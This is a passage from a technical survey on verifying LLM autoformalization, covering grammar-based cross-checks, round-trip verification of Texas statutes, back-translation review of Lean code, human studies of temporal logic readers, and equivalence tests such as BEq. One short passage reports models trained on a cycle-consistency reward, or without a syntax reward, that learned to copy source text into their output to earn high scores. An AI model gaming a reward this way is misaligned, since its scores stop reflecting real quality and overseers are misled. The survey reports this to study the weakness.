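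Human engineers can resolve an ambiguity by asking, but only if the procedure lets them. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements. Independent formalization has the same drawback if formalizers work in complete isolation. Knight and Leveson compromised in their experiment by letting students email questions about the specification and sending the answer to every student if a question revealed a general flaw.

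### A second version from a grammar

Versions made by different methods may have different weak points. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of a joint failure. If θ_A and θ_B are the error chances of two methods, both are wrong with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

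The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the items that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second method in the example with 1,000 statements also has 100 hard statements, but a different 100. The two methods are then both wrong on about 4 statements, fewer than the 10 that independence would give.

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, applies this idea to logical translations of English sentences. A language model writes the translation that needs checking. The versions to compare it with come from a grammar that linguists wrote by hand:

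1. The English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules for English, produces the possible grammatical analyses of the sentence.
2. A program works out the different ways in which words such as "every", "some" and "not" can combine. "Every student saw a teacher" can mean that each student saw some teacher or other, or that there is one teacher whom all the students saw.
3. Fixed rules turn each of these readings into a logical formula.
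4. An SMT solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

FOL-Proof accepts a formula if it matches at least one reading of the sentence, so two people who choose different legitimate readings can both pass. It rejects a formula only after a complete search finds no match among the readings it can handle. If the search is incomplete or the solver runs out of time, it abstains.

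Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 3,000 translations by the three small language models. Only 692, less than a quarter, matched the reference formulas. FOL-Proof accepted all 692 and ten others, so its accepted-error rate was 1.4%. In five of the ten, the sentence was ambiguous and the reference formula covered only one of its meanings. The other five are real errors for most purposes, because FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of sentences like "some A is not P". The grammar permits that reading, but hardly anyone who says "some patients are not insured" means that no patient is insured.

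These good results come from simple sentences in artificial test collections. Even there, FOL-Proof accepted only 78% of the correct reference translations in one of them, ProofWriter, and abstained on the rest. When Clark and Katz had it answer ProofWriter's questions using only accepted translations, every answer was right, but it could answer only a quarter of the questions.

FOL-Proof's formulas also depend on conversion rules, not just the grammar. Each collection has its own conventions, such as whether "the cat" names an individual or a kind of animal, so each has its own rules, which a language model helped to write. Clark and Katz tested those rules partly on cases from the same collections, so the error rate on unfamiliar text could be higher. FOL-Proof also needs the names in a formula to match the words of the sentence, because it does not recognize synonyms in general. It works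 only from the words, so it cannot supply an assumption that the author left unstated.

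## A round trip through ordinary language: Texas traffic and wildlife law

Clark and Katz's grammar works on simple sentences, but statutes are full of conditions and exceptions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) instead get a second formal version by a round trip through ordinary language. This method needs no reference statement, which is useful in law, where trusted formal statements are rare.

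### Three translations and one query

Each stage is a separate call to a language model, with no memory of the other calls:

1. The model reads the legal rule and writes a formula.
2. It reads only this first formula and writes an English rule, the back-translation.
3. It reads only the back-translation and writes a second formula.

An SMT solver then compares the two formulas. They must use the same terms for this to work, so every call includes a fixed vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues drafted it by hand, had a language model extend it, and corrected the result. The traffic vocabulary has 186 functions and predicates, such as a vehicle's speed at a given time or whether it is on a given roadway.

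Take an invented rule: "A driver may not pass a stopped school bus unless the bus driver waves the car on." With three yes-or-no variables, the first formula F could be

(stopped ∧ ¬waved) ⇒ ¬pass,

which means that if the bus has stopped and its driver has not waved, the car does not pass. Suppose the back-translation loses the exception and reads "A driver may not pass a stopped school bus." The second formula G is then

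stopped ⇒ ¬pass.

The solver searches for values that satisfy ¬(F = G), which means that the two formulas differ. If there are none, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the formulas are equivalent. Here it returns SAT and a counterexample in which all three variables are true. The bus has stopped, its driver has waved and the car passes, which F allows but G forbids. The formulas agree on the other seven combinations of values. The real formulas are longer, but the solver settled every query in under a second.

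In this example the first formula is faithful, so the failed check is a false alarm.

### Diagnosis and repair

When the formulas differ, a language model reads all four texts (the rule, the back-translation and both formulas). It checks the stages in order, identifies the first one that changed the meaning and explains the error. Another call redoes that stage with the explanation in its prompt, the system regenerates the later stages, and the solver compares the formulas again. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

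One of the Texas rules forbids driving over an unprotected fire hose without the consent of the fire official in command. Claude's first formula prohibited the vehicle from being on a roadway if a hose lay there and the driver had no consent. The second formula instead required the vehicle to be stopped. The solver found the difference, the diagnosis attributed the error to stage 3, and the repaired second formula matched the first.

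Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent. For comparison, it includes a simpler repair method that regenerates the translations without a diagnosis.

| Rules and model | Before repair | Regeneration without diagnosis | Repair with the model's own diagnosis | Repair with Claude's diagnosis |
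|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | same |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | same |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Diagnosis clearly helped Claude on traffic law, but its advantage over plain regeneration disappeared in two reruns on wildlife law. GPT did no better with its own diagnoses than with regeneration, probably because it almost always attributed the error to stage 1 (in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic law and 97% on wildlife law). Without the instruction to check the stages in order, those shares fell to 9% and 16%. GPT's translations reached 94.7% only when Claude diagnosed them.

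These percentages measure how often a model's two formulas agree. Amrollahi and colleagues used an automatic measure and a small human check to find out whether agreement is correlated with faithfulness.

### Are the formulas that pass more faithful?

The automatic measure comes from a language-inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. It compared each original rule with its back-translation in both directions and put the pair into one of six categories. Amrollahi and colleagues count a rule as having drifted if the model classed the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. Across all the repair methods combined, 16.2% of the passing rules had drifted, compared with 28.7% of the failing ones. These figures cover 1,585 results from only 227 rules, nearly all counted seven times. The gap already existed before any repair, when the rates were 15.1% and 24.1%.

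This measure has several weaknesses:

- The language-inference model sometimes takes a difference in legal wording for a contradiction, for instance between "shall yield the right-of-way" and "must not enter the intersection". When Amrollahi and colleagues read a handful of the flagged rules that had passed, they found that most had really changed meaning, often because an exemption had turned into an obligation.
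- Two of the other categories, "strengthened" and "weakened", do not count as drift, although a dropped condition would typically produce one of them. If they counted, the rates would be about 49% for passing rules and 54% for failing ones, a much smaller gap. That count would be too harsh, because Amrollahi and colleagues attribute many of the "strengthened" results to wordy back-translations of correct formulas.
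- The measure looks at the back-translation and not at the first formula, which is the one a user would keep. A mistake in stage 2 can both make the check fail and raise the drift score, even if the first formula is perfect. Some of the gap therefore has nothing to do with the quality of the formalization.

The human check avoids these problems because the annotator compared the first formula directly with the law. The annotator checked 25 of Claude's formalizations, 14 from rules that passed the round trip and 11 from rules that failed. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, has training in formal methods and did not see the solver's verdicts.

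| Round trip | Formulas read | Faithful | One detail off | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 14 formulas that passed the check, 1 (7%) was not fully faithful, compared with 3 of the 11 that failed (27%). None of the 25 was badly wrong. This is the most direct evidence about the method, and it points in the direction Amrollahi and colleagues expected, but the sample is too small to establish that the check separates good formulas from bad ones. If the verdict were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of flawed formulas is 0.2% to 34% among those that pass and 6% to 61% among those that fail. Finding no badly wrong formulas among the 14 that passed is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

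With only one annotator, we also don't know how often a second reader would have agreed, especially on what counts as one detail off. Hiding the verdicts kept the annotator from favoring the passing rules, but an author may still judge the system's output more kindly than an outsider would. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the result as a directional anchor rather than an exact rate.

The sample is more informative about false alarms. Of the 11 rules that failed the round trip, eight had a faithful first formula, and even the low end of the 95% interval for that share is 39%. A failed round trip is therefore weak evidence that the first formula is unfaithful.

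As a rough estimate, if the sample's shares held for all 227 of Claude's first attempts (115 passed and 112 failed), about 39 formulas would be flawed. The check would reject 31 of them, along with 81 of the 188 faithful formulas, a false-alarm rate of 43%. Flawed formulas would make up 7% of the accepted ones, compared with 17% overall.

### An omission survives the trip

Suppose stage 1 drops the exception from the school bus rule and writes "stopped ⇒ ¬pass". The back-translation, "A driver may not pass a stopped school bus", accurately renders this formula, so formalizing it again gives "stopped ⇒ ¬pass". The solver finds no difference between the two formulas, and the rule passes the check even though its formal version forbids something the law allows.

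The check cannot catch this mistake because stages 2 and 3 work without the original rule. If both stages preserve meaning, the second formula is equivalent to the first, even when the first misstates the rule. The check therefore fails only when stage 2 or 3 changes the meaning. The diagnosing model does compare the first formula with the law, but only for rules that have already failed the check.

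The repaired fire-hose rule seems to be a real case of this. The law covers only unprotected hoses and requires consent from the official in command, but the back-translation covers any hose on a roadway and requires consent from "the fire department". Amrollahi and colleagues call the back-translation a faithful paraphrase of the first formula, so that formula had presumably already lost both details. The formula also bars the vehicle from the whole roadway, while the law only forbids driving over the hose. The repaired formulas are the same in all these respects, so the rule passes the check.

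A limited vocabulary makes such omissions more likely. After three rounds of repair, 22 traffic rules still failed for Claude, and about 14 of them needed a distinction that the vocabulary had no term for, such as the difference between being near a safety zone and being at its ends. If the two formalizations make up for a missing term in different ways, the check fails and someone may notice the gap, but the rule passes if both leave the condition out.

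Added assumptions survive the round trip in the same way. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models reasoning formally about contracts introduce assumptions the text does not state. If stage 1 adds such an assumption to a formula, an accurate back-translation will state it, and stage 3 will formalize it as part of the rule.

If passing rules are more faithful, the likeliest reason is that long and complicated rules are hard at every stage, so the rules that go wrong in stage 2 or 3 tend to be the ones that also went wrong in stage 1. A round trip depends on this shared difficulty, which weakens independent formalization. Stage 3 may also expose an occasional mistake by correcting it. If the back-translation requires drivers to pass a stopped school bus, for example, a model may assume a slip and write the sensible rule instead. But if a rule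 is missing a condition and still plausible, the model has no reason to correct it. Machine translation researchers know the same limitation, and Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) note in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* that a round trip is not always a reliable proxy for the quality of the forward translation.

A check that returns to the source text can catch omissions, as an earlier system for software, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), shows. Clover starts with a program, an English description of it and formal annotations, which state what the program requires and guarantees. Six checks test whether the three agree. One is a proof that the program satisfies its annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. Clover accepted 45 of 60 correct textbook programs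 when each check had one attempt and 52 when each had ten, and it rejected all 240 deliberately corrupted versions. In 60 of these, the only change was weaker annotations. Generating new annotations from the description and comparing them with the originals exposed all 60, though the same check also rejected 9 of the 60 correct programs. Translating the annotations into English and asking GPT-4 to compare the two descriptions was less reliable. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check accepted every correct program but rejected only 40 to 70% of each kind of corrupted one, and Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often overlooked missing details. Among 33 programs from an existing collection written by people, Clover found six wrong ones but also rejected three correct ones. Clover cannot detect a special case that is missing from the program, the description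 and the annotations alike.

### Repairing until the versions agree

Repair raises the number of rules that pass, but a pass after repair may be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. One reason is that only a repair of stage 1 can improve the formula the user keeps, and on traffic law about three quarters of Claude's diagnoses placed the error in stage 2 or 3. The system then rewrites the back-translation or the second formula to fit, so a first formula that failed the check can later pass unchanged. This removes a false alarm if the first formula was right, but if it was wrong, the repair hides a disagreement that might have led someone to examine it.

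The diagnosis can also pass information from the first formula to the second. In the fire-hose case, the explanation given to stage 3 included the exact conclusion to write, `(not (on_roadway v r t))`, which was the conclusion of the first formula. The prompt restricts the explanation to the texts next to the faulty stage, but the diagnosing model was also given the first formula. A second formula written with that help is not an independent formalization of the back-translation.

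The loop stops as soon as the formulas agree, so it selects for agreement, whatever the cause. Training a model to agree takes this problem further. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) rewarded a small model when the back-translation of its Lean output resembled the source text. The average similarity score on new problems rose from 0.51 to 0.67. But when the output looked much like ordinary English, the back-translator sometimes reproduced the source word for word, which gave even a bad formalization a perfect score. *FormaRL* (2025) describes a cruder version, in which a model trained without a reward for valid syntax quickly learned to copy sentences from the problem into its answer. The Texas experiment involved no training, and its formulas had to be valid and use the fixed vocabulary, so copying the English text would not have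 worked.

The drift scores do not show that the repaired rules were worse. When each model used its own diagnoses, repair turned 120 failing results into passing ones. Of these, 18 (15%) had drifted, the same share as among the 258 results that passed without repair. But these scores do not count omissions as drift, and the published human judgments do not separate rules that passed at once from those that passed only after repair.

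## Back-translation for a reviewer: a numerical analysis textbook and experiments with human readers

A round trip usually misses a condition that the formalizer dropped, but a reviewer can notice the omission by comparing the back-translation with the source text. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this check on a textbook that AI agents had translated into Lean.

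The book is John Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*. Mathlib covers little of the subject, so the agents had to write many definitions themselves. They formalized 96 of the book's 175 statements, and the code compiles. Meek and colleagues report that it contains no "sorry", but they also list 12 statements with unfinished proofs.

### Scoring a blind translation

The check uses two language models from different developers:

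1. The translator, DeepSeek V4 Pro, receives a Lean declaration with its name and kind (theorem, definition and so on), but nothing from the book. It has to write the statement as a textbook would, keeping every hypothesis and quantifier.
2. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives this English text, the book's statement and the prose just before it, but no Lean code. It answers whether the back-translation implies the book's statement, and whether the book's statement implies the back-translation.
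3. The score is 3 if both answers are yes, 2 if only the first is yes, and 1 if the first is no.

A score of 2 counts as acceptable, because a formal statement that claims more than the book also establishes the book's claim. The prompt includes a warning that an extra assumption makes a theorem weaker, not stronger. In logic, a true statement implies every other true statement, so the two questions, taken literally, could not distinguish between true theorems. For this reason, the rubric also requires similar meaning.

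Meek and colleagues compared this with a direct check, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro read the Lean code next to the book's statement and answered the same two questions. Each check covered 95 statements.

| Score | Back-translation check | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (equivalent) | 44 | 51 |
| 2 (stronger than the book) | 13 | 4 |
| 1 (different) | 38 | 40 |

The totals are similar, but the two checks agreed on only 69 statements (72.6%), counting scores of 2 and 3 as acceptance. Together with the totals, this means that both accepted 43 statements and both rejected 26, while 12 passed only the direct check and 14 passed only the back-translation check. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the translator in one check and the judge in the other, so if it misread a Lean convention, both checks could be wrong.

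Two of the paper's authors who know Lean re-graded 20 statements from the direct check. They agreed with all ten acceptances in the sample and eight of the ten rejections. In both disagreements, the judge had mistaken an input to a Lean definition for an added assumption. The book calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition follows a Mathlib convention and takes the constant as an input, so that users can write "there is a constant" themselves.

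Meek and colleagues report no such human check of the back-translation verdicts, but their sample of 20 graded statements allows a rough estimate. If it is representative, all 55 statements that passed the direct check are faithful, and so are 8 of the 40 that failed. The back-translation check accepted 14 of those 40, so at least 6 of its 57 acceptances (11%) were wrong. It also rejected 12 of the 55, so it rejected at least 19% of the faithful statements, against about 13% for the direct check. The sample is so small that these figures are very uncertain, and as many as 26% of the direct check's own acceptances could be wrong. Still, I see no evidence here that a model judges better from the English than from the code, and the English is useful mainly to people who cannot read Lean.

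### What the audit found in code that compiled

The eight rejections that the human graders confirmed fall into a few patterns:

- Missing parts, the most common: one definition in the book introduces three related quantities through four equations, and the Lean version defines only one of the three.
- Added assumptions: the book states Theorem 514A without any condition on the size of a matrix, and the Lean version requires a bound on it.
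- Restricted range: Theorem 550A is about matrices of any size n, and the Lean code proves seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7.

Lean accepted all of these. An accurate English translation would make each of them visible to someone who knows numerical analysis and no Lean.

The rubric is inconsistent about the last pattern. A back-translation that covers only some of the cases, in several separate statements, can score 2, which counts as acceptable. But the judge's prompt gives a restriction to n from 1 to 7 as an example that scores 1. That example matches Theorem 550A, so Meek and colleagues apparently adjusted the prompt to fit statements that the judge then graded. The check may therefore do worse on another book.

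The direct check also rejected a theorem after the agents had removed assumptions that its proof does not need. Meek and colleagues call the rejection correct, although under their rubric a theorem with fewer assumptions is stronger and should score 2.

They ran the same checks on two formalizations by other groups. The back-translation check rejected 19% of the statements from RepoProver's version of an algebraic combinatorics textbook, and 26% of those from M2F, a project that covers mathematical analysis. For M2F, however, the "source" was nearly always a comment that M2F had written above its own code. A system that misunderstood the book would probably make the same mistake in the comment, so the 26% mostly measures how often M2F's code fails to match its own comments.

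### How the translator or the reader can miss an error

Translators can hide an error by writing what the statement should say. Even a word-for-word translation can hide one. The Lean statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is false for n = 0, because natural-number subtraction in Lean stops at zero and the left side is then 1. The English "for every natural number n, (n − 1) + 1 = n" is accurate symbol by symbol, but few readers would object to it.

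*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) includes an error that a back-translation could more easily hide. The source theorem says that a function g on a region of the complex plane has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and takes every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. In the Lean version, the second condition says only that for every loop in the region there is some loop, starting at the right point, that can shrink to a point. It never applies g to the original loop. A loop that stays in one place always qualifies, so the condition is always true. A translator who knows the theorem could easily write "g takes every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point" and so put the lost condition back. Two language models and three human reviewers read the Lean code directly, and all five marked it as wrong.

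Translators can also go wrong by relying on a definition's name. Suppose a file defines `IsPrime n` to mean that every divisor of n is either 1 or n. The number 1 satisfies this definition but is not prime. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the formal version is easier to prove with this definition because 1 can be one of the two numbers. A translator who sees only the theorem will write "the sum of two primes", which matches the source exactly despite the error. Meek and colleagues' translator could make this mistake because it received each declaration without the definitions used in it.

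Library names can mislead too. Mathlib's `HasSum` appears to mean only that a series adds up to a given number. For real numbers it also implies absolute convergence, which means the series still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value. Zhang and colleagues found an output that used `HasSum` where the textbook assumed only ordinary convergence. Two language models and two of three human reviewers had accepted it.

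A reader may miss an error in a formal statement even when the translation is perfect. Suppose a robot has to bring a flag home within 30 steps, and the formal rule is correctly translated as "At some step from 0 to 20 the robot is at the flag, and at some step from 0 to 30 the robot is at home." A robot that starts at home meets the second condition at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. Most readers will instead picture a robot that goes out and comes back.

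A language model acting as the reader can be far too lenient. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined formal versions of competition problems by two models, Herald and Kimina. Herald's automated judge translates each formal statement back into English and asks a language model whether the result matches the source. The paper reports that this judge passed 97.5% of Herald's statements, while people passed 62.7%. If both percentages cover the same statements, at least 36% of those the judge accepted were unfaithful by the human standard. For Kimina, the judge passed 98.4% and people passed 90.6%, so by the same reasoning at least 8% of the accepted statements were unfaithful. When a judge passes nearly everything, the error rate among the statements it accepts is close to the overall error rate of the model it is checking.

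### Hiding comments and separating the roles

The simplest precaution is to remove comments before anyone translates or reviews the code. A translator who copies the source text from a comment produces a perfect match even if the code means something different. Zhang and colleagues removed the comments from their agent's code before three of their reviewers saw it.

Names are harder to hide. Meek and colleagues call their translator blind, but its input included names such as `algebraicStability_identity`, which give clues about the theorem. A stricter procedure would give the project's own definitions neutral names and show the translator their contents. Mathlib's names would have to stay, because the translator cannot understand the code without them.

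Showing a model the library definitions may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions behind 74 outputs that it or a second judge had rejected. Human reviewers considered 16 of these faithful, and GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of them with and without the definitions. Of the 58 unfaithful outputs, it accepted one without the definitions and none with them. Because the sample contained only rejected outputs, the experiment mainly shows that the definitions did not reduce false rejections. It hardly tests whether they would help a model find an error hidden behind a name.

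Separating the translator from the judge addresses a different problem. A translator who has seen the source may repeat it, and a judge who also wrote the translation is likely to read it the way it was meant. *AIProver* (2026) describes a further safeguard, used when writing English descriptions for Lean files that had none. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the English, and CriticLeanGPT, a model trained to judge whether Lean code matches a text, compares it with the code. Claude revises the English until CriticLeanGPT accepts it, and a person looks at files that never pass. A review could use the same step to check a translation before a human reads it.

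*AIProver* argues that back-translation is easier than formalization because a formal statement spells out every hypothesis. It also argues that the typical errors in back-translation are omissions and loose paraphrases, which a judge can catch. The example with (n − 1) + 1 is neither, so a judge could well miss it. *AIProver* also assumes that a different model does not share the writer's blind spots, but Clark and Katz's results with three models from different companies show that this is not guaranteed. Even the fixed templates in Amazon's service would reproduce a misleading name or a forgotten zero.

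### How well do people judge a specification?

The best experiments on human readers come from robotics, where engineers write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its main operators mean "at every step", "at some step" and "until".

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. Most came from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a set of rules, and had to decide whether the rules were valid (every plan that follows them wins the game), no plan could follow them, or some plan could follow them and lose. The rules appeared as a formula, a decision tree, or English text with one condition per line.

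Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Some of the wrong answers may have been rejections for the wrong reason, so the score may understate how well people could tell valid rules from invalid ones. Participants did well on valid rules but were wrong more often than right on rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped checking once they found one winning plan, which is the mistake in the flag example above.

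The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants preferred the English text. Siu told MIT News that the rules amounted to no more than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system."

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong.

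Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve the results by making readers work through examples. Their 55 participants had only two answers to choose from, valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. One group only read the formulas. Two other groups had to draw three winning runs before they could call a rule set valid, or one losing run before they could call it invalid. One of these two groups was told immediately whether each run obeyed the rules. Average accuracy was 62% for the readers, 66% for those who drew runs without feedback and 67% for those who drew with feedback. The differences were not significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

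In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. People who wrongly approved faulty rules tended to draw legal runs, and did so more often than people who correctly rejected them. Some participants therefore rejected faulty rules because of a loss that the rules did not allow, and a correct verdict reached this way would not help anyone repair the rules.

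Participants in both experiments had a harder task than comparing two texts. They had to work out all the consequences of the rules and compare them with a goal, whereas a reviewer of a back-translation can go through two sentences clause by clause. The results apply more directly when there is no source text and the reviewer has to compare the English with what was meant.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people translate between English and short temporal logic formulas about colored lights or a toy locomotive. The participants were two groups of students (57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before. When translating formulas into English, the student groups made errors in 23% and 24% of their answers and the researchers in 15%. When translating English into formulas, both student groups made errors in 47% of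 their answers and the researchers in 28%. People made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them, which supports back-translation, but even the experienced researchers mistranslated about one short formula in seven.

Many of their errors turned the formula into a more natural statement. One formula means that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Several people in every group wrote that this happens whenever the light is on, which would require an "always" that the formula lacks. Another formula means that after any step with the red light on, the light goes off and then comes on again. Some people wrote that the light blinks forever, but the formula is also true if the light never comes on.

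"Until" caused trouble for a different reason. In temporal logic, "red until green" requires that green eventually comes on, but about half of the larger student group thought that red could stay on forever. The translation "red is on until green is on" is correct, but readers with either interpretation will accept it. To expose the difference, a translator has to write that green comes on at some point and that red stays on up to then.

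| Study | Readers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 62, mostly without training | Do these rules guarantee a win? (three answers) | 45% correct |
| Hurley and colleagues | 55, mostly without training | The same question (two answers) | 65% correct |
| Greenman and colleagues | 68 students | Translate a short formula into English | 76–77% correct |
| Greenman and colleagues | 29 researchers | Translate a short formula into English | 85% correct |

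### Expert reviewers disagree too

Zhang and colleagues' reviewers had much more training. All had studied mathematics or computer science at graduate level, and two were authors of the paper. They read Lean code next to statements from university textbooks and scored the match from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counting as faithful. They did not see the verdicts of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two language models that had judged the same outputs.

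In a random sample of 59 outputs from Aristotle, an AI system for Lean, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. On 69 outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed on only 70% to 75%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since most of these outputs were bad. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27.

Some disagreements are about how strict to be. In one case, the source problem is to prove that a certain map between groups is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because Mathlib's definition of the map already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. The reviewers gave this version scores of 7, 10 and 6.

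Other disagreements come from details that one reader knows and another overlooks. A textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but does not contain the identity. One reviewer gave this output 10, and the other two gave it 5 and 2.

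The accepted-error rate depends heavily on the rule for combining such scores. The two language models together accepted 46 of the 59 Aristotle outputs, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 44 of these, for a rate of 4%. All three reviewers scored 44 of the 46 accepted outputs, and they unanimously approved 32 of those. Requiring unanimous approval gives a rate of 27%.

Lean can settle some of these disputes. Later checks showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful outputs. One was the statement with `HasSum`. Another left out the assumption that a is at most b and is false without it. The third was the claim that a group has the same structure as an object that cannot be a group.

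Zhang and colleagues also used Lean to examine GPT-5.2's rejections of 54 statements written by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In nine cases GPT-5.2 had given a reason that looked mathematically wrong, and Lean refuted four of these reasons. One of the four was that the product of two swaps is the inverse of a certain rotation of three elements, when it is actually the rotation itself. Of the other five, three were about whether a definition matches the textbook's, which Lean cannot decide, and checking the other two needed a theorem that Mathlib lacks.

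Lean also proved four of the rejected statements equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 was wrong to reject them, as long as the reviewers were right about the accepted versions. Refuting GPT-5.2's reason for rejecting a statement is weaker evidence, since the statement may have some other fault.

These false alarms matter more as formalizers improve. Human reviewers confirmed 53 of the 64 rejections GPT-5.2 made of an older agent's statements (83%). For the two newer models, a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected statements (7%). That review misses about one in six human-confirmed errors, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap. A person who has to read mostly false alarms may stop taking rejections seriously.

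### A lay reader and a mathematician who knows Lean

A reader who doesn't know Lean depends entirely on the translator and can't check how the code defines terms such as "prime" or "closed under inverses". If they know the subject, they can still notice a missing case or an unfamiliar assumption, as in the errors from Butcher's textbook. A reader who knows neither Lean nor the subject can compare wording, but may not be able to tell a harmless paraphrase from a change of meaning.

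A mathematician who knows Lean can open the definitions, try the statement at zero, and recognize habits such as the one that misled the judge about power-bounded matrices. None of these studies measured how much this helps, because none gave the same statements to both kinds of reader or compared reading the code with reading a back-translation. The mixed scores for the matrix statement suggest that expert readers don't always look up a definition when its name seems familiar.

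## Proving two Lean statements equivalent: from BEq to SemantEq

When reviewers disagree about a formal statement, a proof that the new statement and a trusted reference imply each other can sometimes settle the disagreement, as it did for some of GPT-5.2's rejections. But any two theorems imply each other, even unrelated ones, so such a proof doesn't by itself show that two statements mean the same thing.

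### Any two theorems are equivalent

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) uses "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" as an example of unrelated statements that can be proved equivalent. To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the assumption that 5 is prime and use Mathlib's proof that √2 is irrational. The other direction works the same way. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that 1 + 1 = 2 is now provably equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean has proofs of both.

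Any two false statements are equivalent too, since anything follows from an assumption that a prover can refute. For example, Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so it is equivalent to 0 = 1.

A plain equivalence proof is informative when nobody can prove or disprove either statement on its own. Unsolved conjectures meet this condition, and so do the Texas traffic rules that an SMT solver compared, because a traffic rule isn't a theorem. Textbook exercises are the worst case because they are all supposed to be theorems. A prover that can prove two unrelated exercises separately can also prove them equivalent, so as provers improve, the check accepts more unrelated pairs.

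Lean has a much stricter test, called definitional equality, which only computes and unfolds definitions. It treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but not x + y = z and y + x = z, because exchanging x and y requires a theorem. Even n + 0 and 0 + n fail this test. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 reduces to n, whereas 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that definitional equality recognized 36% of a model's correct translations of competition problems and 6% of its correct translations of textbook exercises.

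### BEq and BEq+ restrict the search

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), a test between these extremes. To check whether the reference follows from the candidate, BEq gives Lean the candidate as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and sets the reference as the goal. It first runs `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the available assumptions for something that proves the goal. If that fails, a language model writes a proof using only eleven of Lean's proof commands, called tactics. The eleven include tactics that introduce a variable, apply a known result or rewrite with an equation, but none that carry out long calculations automatically. BEq then repeats the check with the two statements swapped.

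One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a theorem about finite groups with an even number of elements. One version writes this condition as `Even (card G)` and the other as `card G % 2 = 0`, meaning that division by 2 leaves no remainder. The two-line proof uses `exact?` to find the library fact that connects the two conditions, and the rest follows from the assumed theorem.

The papers on these methods count equivalent pairs as positives, so 100% precision means that a method accepted no pairs that weren't equivalent, and low recall means that it rejected many that were. On 200 pairs labeled by experts, BEq had 100% precision, compared with 70.6% for the best earlier method.

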